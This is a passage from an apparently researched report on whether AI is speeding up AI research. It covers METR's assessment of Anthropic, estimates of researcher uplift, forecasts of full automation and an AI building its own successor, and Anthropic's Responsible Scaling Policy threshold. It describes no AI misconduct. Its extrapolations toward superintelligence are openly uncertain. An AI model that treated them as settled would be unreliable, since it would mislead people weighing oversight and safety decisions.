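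Doctors who get used to AI that highlights growths may search less carefully. But the study compared results over time and was not a randomised trial, and Liu and colleagues class it with largely correlational evidence. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also below the earlier figure. That suggests something besides skill had changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The study justifies running a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish how much skill the doctors lost, if any.

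Some workers seem to keep part of what they gain from AI after they stop using it. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. Senior lawyers may learn more from a draft because they can already tell which parts are good.

None of these trials followed people through a career, or even through a school year and then a year without AI. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before their last test, and most of the other experiments tested people on the same day. So these trials don't show whether a gain of 0.3 standard deviations lasts a year, or whether small losses from daily use add up. Northcutt and colleagues point out that in a long study, the AI tutors would be out of date before the results appeared.

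*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data on AI adoption mostly measures how people use the skills they already have and provides little information about how they form new ones. A firm's output could rise for years while its junior staff learned less than their predecessors, and the firm might discover this only when its senior staff retired.

### Learning what no human knew

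All the tutors in these trials taught things that some people already knew, so their lessons could help more people become skilled without raising the highest level of human skill. Board games can test whether people learn something no human knew from a machine, because the strongest programs play far better than any human and professionals compete without their help.

Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after the AI program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves that had not appeared in any earlier recorded game, and the quality of such moves improved.

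There is no comparison group of professionals who never heard of AlphaGo, so other changes in training may have contributed. Still, a sharp improvement after more than 60 years with almost none is hard to explain without AI. A program may also rate moves more highly when they resemble its own, but it beats everyone, so its ratings are a reasonable standard. This is probably the best evidence in any field that an AI system has improved the highest level of human thinking, although it concerns a single game with exact rules.

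Go professionals had to work out for themselves why the machine's moves were good. Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the reasons from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to particular strategic ideas.
2. They kept an idea only if a weaker network could learn it from examples, as a sign that it was teachable.
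3. They discarded ideas that were already common in human games.
4. They gave four top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated the remaining ideas, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions.

All four players did better on the new positions than on the first set. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement could come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The method still matters because it doesn't rely on the AI being able to explain itself. But it needs a system whose answers are known to be better than ours, which is hard to establish outside games and some parts of mathematics and science.

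### Selecting embryos

Bostrom's description of intelligence amplification also includes research on human cognition, and he has proposed changing the brain's biology as well as how people are educated. He has analysed embryo selection most closely. Couples having fertility treatment usually produce several embryos, and a clinic could use each embryo's DNA to estimate the IQ of the person it would become, then implant the one with the highest estimate.

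The expected gain over choosing at random is

gain = *s* × *i*(*n*)

where *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and *i*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* embryos tends to be. For ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) set *s* at 7.5 IQ points. That is roughly the right value if genetic differences account for half the variation in IQ and a DNA test can read all of them.

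No test could do that. Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos using the genetic scores then available would add only about 2.5 points. This implies an *s* of about 1.6, which the last column below uses for the other cases.

| Number of embryos | Shulman and Bostrom's estimate | With the genetic scores of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 0.9 points |
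| 10 | 11.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 5.3 points |

Better genetic data can move results from the right-hand column towards the middle one. Each additional embryo adds less than the one before, and couples often have fewer than ten to choose from. The critics' figures therefore apply to the technology of their day, while Shulman and Bostrom's are closer to an upper limit for a single round of selection.

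Several rounds of embryo selection could go further than one. Bostrom describes "iterated" selection, in which scientists take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. Ten or more generations might fit into a few years of laboratory work. Biologists have grown working mouse eggs from stem cells. In people, errors could build up from round to round, and genes chosen for their effect on test scores may have other effects that nobody discovers until the children grow up.

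AI could plausibly help with the genetic prediction and the laboratory work, but children would still take just as long to grow up. Someone born after selection in 2030 would be unlikely to contribute to research on better selection before about 2055. An AI company that released a new model every six months would produce 50 generations of models in those 25 years. Human selection would have completed one cycle and, even on Shulman and Bostrom's optimistic figure, raised the IQ of the children involved by 11.5 points.

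### Whether human learning can feed on itself

Teaching can work within a single generation. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that people might improve through what they call recursive human self-improvement. This requires that the technology make people more capable, that more capable people be better at using it, and that their better use keep producing further gains. *StudentBench* tests only the first condition, and only on the GRE.

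Capable people may use AI better. In Nigeria, students with higher grades before the programme gained more from it, and on Codeforces the elite competitors showed no sign of slower progress. But these people were already stronger before they used AI. None of these trials tested for recursion, which would require making a random group more capable through AI tutoring, then giving that group and a comparison group the same new subject to learn with AI. If the tutored group learned faster, that would be evidence of recursion.

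Even if a loop of this kind worked, it would run only as fast as people can study. The cheapest tutor in the GRE trial cost less than seven cents a session, so teaching a million students for an hour would cost about $67,000. Human tutors would cost $75 million at the $75 an hour that Northcutt and colleagues assume. The students would still spend a million hours, or about 500 working years, and the next million students would need just as long. AIDE² took eight days to produce a better research agent, but anyone with the code can immediately run a second copy of that agent.

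## Measurements and surveys of AI's part in building AI

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, but nobody can observe how fast the companies would have progressed with the same staff and chips but without AI. Researchers estimate that pace from a company's past progress, from people working with different AI tools, or from what employees believe.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

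The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

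Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from released models alone could also reflect a single jump from Claude Mythos Preview, after which progress returned to its old pace. For example, if scores normally rise 7 points a year and one release adds an extra 7, scores rise 14 points that year but only 7 the next. Newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

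The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, and according to Brinsa, most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would exaggerate the change.

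Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The evidence that progress sped up is fairly good, but the evidence for the size of the speedup is poor and of little use for judging work without a clear right answer.

Anthropic reports that, on a public measure, the length of the tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months earlier.

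### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed, partly by considering other explanations, that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

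In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the rest of METR's reasoning for this judgment. She accepts the judgment anyway.

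If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, its pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

Human ideas can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed that technique, so a faster trend in scores could come from one good invention, without AI speeding up AI research.

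Chips for experiments are another candidate, separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas on. The argument uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

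If labour and research compute both grow fourfold, software progress becomes four times as fast, and labour accounts for 55 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the extra labour may come from new staff rather than AI, and Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too. But the extra chips were still necessary, so a government could slow this kind of acceleration by restricting research compute, which is the policy Tadepalli's analysis supports.

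METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. The assessment therefore describes a company improving faster with AI's help rather than a model building its own successor.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder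 to check.

Outsiders can therefore examine the estimate of 1.9, at least in outline, but they have almost nothing to test the 80 percent figure with and must decide how far to trust METR. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates.

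Publishing the hidden evidence would let more people debate the answer, but that evidence may not settle it either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

A company could share some of this information without helping its rivals. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, how a company divides its compute, and what share of research spending goes to machines instead of people. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. These totals could show that AI was taking over research without revealing how any one company trains its models.

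### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic publishes other figures more freely, and these mostly measure activity. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The first figure measures only who typed the code. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for a chip, writes practically all the instructions that computers carry out, but it doesn't do all the programming. Engineers at Anthropic still choose the goals and review the results. The share also can't rise much further, so it will soon be useless for measuring progress.

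Two of Anthropic's other measures are closer to research. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The trend is only a rough measure of improvement, because another Claude model judged whether the attempts succeeded and the mix of tasks changed over time. It understates the improvement if engineers had begun to give Claude harder work, and overstates it if they had learned which tasks suit Claude.

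The time saved can grow much faster than the success rate. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 26 percent of the time, delegating saves about 17 minutes on average. At 76 percent, it saves about 107 minutes.

The second measure tests judgment about what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. A judge given the session's outcome rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's own choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The rise shows that models are getting better at choosing a next step, but not that they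 choose better than researchers, because the first set contains only researchers' mistakes.

### From eight times the code to research

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also think, read, plan experiments and talk to one another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure does imply. In his simplest model, researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and

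research output = code^½ × other work^½

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa calls this factor the researcher uplift, meaning that AI helps as much as if each researcher did everything 2.8 times as fast.

Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how well extra code can replace other work.

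| σ | Rise in coding speed needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so coding speed must rise enormously to produce eight times as much code, but if it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on code, and a smaller rise is enough. The two effects almost cancel when code output rises by *e*², about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight.

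The model relies on two doubtful assumptions, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one and that researchers divide their time in the best way for research. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks as those who could not. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.8 reduces it to 4.4-fold. Kwa also corrects for AI probably helping less with the most critical code, and the two corrections together reduce the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to produce things they would not have bothered with before, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project.

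Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the estimate puts too much weight on a single figure. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold, for which the simple model gives an uplift of 1.6. One reader objected that most of the new code may belong to products such as Claude Code, which bring in money but don't advance research. Rush's numbers are about as plausible as Kwa's, so the eightfold figure is compatible with an uplift of anywhere from roughly 1.6 to 2.8. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers spend their time.

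Research speeds up even less than researchers do, because experiments also need chips. If research compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes software progress 1.8 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, and an uplift of 1.6 makes it 1.3 times as fast.

### Feeling faster and working faster

In its early-2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The slowdown is out of date, because the developers had little practice with AI and used much weaker models than today's, but people may still misjudge how AI affects their speed.

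METR ran another trial in late 2025, but newer models had made the method hard to use. According to Kwa, developers so strongly preferred working with AI that METR could not measure the gain in a randomised trial. A developer who dislikes working without AI may refuse to take part or hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. The remaining tasks would then make AI look less useful than it is.

METR (2026) therefore turned to a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked about two quantities:

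- speed: how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI
- value: how much more useful work the person produced because of AI

Gains in speed and value can differ widely. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of two weeks has gained a lot of speed but perhaps very little value. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Looking back, respondents estimated that their gain in value had been 1.3-fold in March 2025, and they expected it to reach 2.5-fold by March 2027.

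METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

The reported gains are larger inside Anthropic. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if all its technical staff gave up AI and instead worked four times as fast, including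 in meetings. The article describes this as very unlikely. By October, staff voting by emoji in informal polls put their speedup at about 12-fold on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

A newer kind of experiment compares people using different AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

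This experiment measures the gain from one model to a later one, which the economic models require as an input. If all of AI research were like this task, a 1.8-fold gain would meet the threshold of 15 percent per ECI point as long as Fable 5 was less than about four points ahead of Opus 4.6. But speeding up a program is the kind of work AI does best, because running the program shows at once whether a change helped. The experiment was also a pilot with a single task. Repeating it with each new model, and on tasks that are harder to score, could replace much of the guesswork in the surveys.

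### Records that anyone can check

Researchers can study public records without a company's permission and without relying on anyone's memory. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible and publish their code. METR's *Notes* lists an April 2026 study that separated improvements made by people from those made by AI agents. Records in such a contest can arrive at a steady rate even when research is speeding up, because the easy improvements are found first and each new record takes more work. Methods that speed up training for a small model may also not help with a large one.

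In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted every public series of discoveries they could find and looked for a change in slope. The discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, and mathematical results had accelerated somewhat. The discovery of optimizations, meaning faster or more efficient methods, had not accelerated dramatically. Since then, AI systems have settled many more open problems in mathematics.

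Optimizations are the closest of the three to AI research, so this result seems to conflict with METR's assessment of Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that companies are keeping their discoveries secret. They have stronger models than the public does, run them on far more chips, and have strong reasons not to share a better training method. Cunningham and Rush make the same point about their data. But nobody outside the companies can rule out the simpler explanation that AI has not yet sped up this kind of discovery very much.

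Revenue is public too, but total revenue can be misleading because it can accelerate without any company growing faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. OpenAI had grown three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

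### Forecasts and extrapolations

Earlier forecasts give some idea of how surprising these measurements are. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a panel estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple for some two-year period before 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Tripling the rate would produce about six years of ordinary growth in two. If ordinary growth is elevenfold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, effective compute would have to rise nearly two-million-fold in those two years.

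The tripling has not happened. METR's assessment found roughly a doubling over one year at one company, measured on a different scale. But a doubling by 2026 makes a tripling by 2029 more likely than it looked in 2025, and the superforecasters' 8 percent now seems too low. Some specialists also expected less, including Greenblatt, who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

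Predictions of when AI research will be fully automated still differ by several years. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple model in which AI does 99 percent of AI research by about 2032. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In November, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal trends and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

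Cotra reasons from METR's result in the other direction, asking how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. If they used to account for half of progress, they must now improve three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't grown any faster, tripling the pace takes nine times as much work.
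3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work every month.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first two steps, she estimates a four- to ninefold uplift at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps tenfold by now. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold speedup in Anthropic's informal polls.

It is much further from Kwa's estimate. An uplift of 2.5 in Cotra's simple model would raise the overall pace of progress by only about 30 percent. Kwa's figure covers only AI's help with code in the spring of 2026, so AI's contribution may have grown a great deal by October or may extend well beyond coding. If neither is true, AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Tadepalli's extra research compute could explain part of the difference, because step 2 assumes there was none.

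Cotra then considers what happens if faster research produces models that speed up research further. She says a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

The main problem with this extrapolation is that it rests on very little data. METR compared two periods and found a steeper slope in the second, which is evidence that the pace changed once but doesn't show whether it is still rising. If progress stays at twice its old speed, the next two years will bring as much as four years used to, but if the speed doubles again each year, they will bring as much as twelve years used to.

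Compounding is also limited by the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck. Experiments still have to wait for chips. And by Cotra's third step, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace. These are reasons to expect less than the naive extrapolation, but none of them rules it out. One or two more years of data from inside the companies would show whether progress is following the extrapolation or falling short of it.

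### A threshold at twice the pace

Anthropic has made such measurements part of its safety rules. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Cotra summarises it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. First, capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

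A threshold for acceleration addresses METR's criticism that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR also gave little weight to the report's staff survey because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

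Whether Anthropic has crossed the new threshold is in dispute. Its August 2026 risk report stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its models had begun to reach the top of its most concrete tests. Anthropic expressed even less confidence in a private version of the report, which, according to Brinsa, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

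METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

The size of the acceleration depends on the baseline. METR compared the present pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If that rate was 20 percent above METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 times falls to 1.6 times, which is below the threshold. The rule is more lenient about causes. It requires only that AI be a plausible explanation, and even Tadepalli's estimate might satisfy that.

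The threshold may also be too high to give much warning. By Greenblatt's formula, AI has to make researchers 3.5 times as productive before it doubles the pace of research, and Kwa thinks that would basically require AI to do more than 90 percent of the coding. More chips would also speed up research, but that speedup wouldn't count towards the threshold. Kwa calculates that if research compute grew eightfold, research would be about five times as fast by the time AI's contribution reached a factor of two.

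Measuring the pace also takes time, because a change in slope shows up only after several models. METR published its judgment about the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in 32 weeks.
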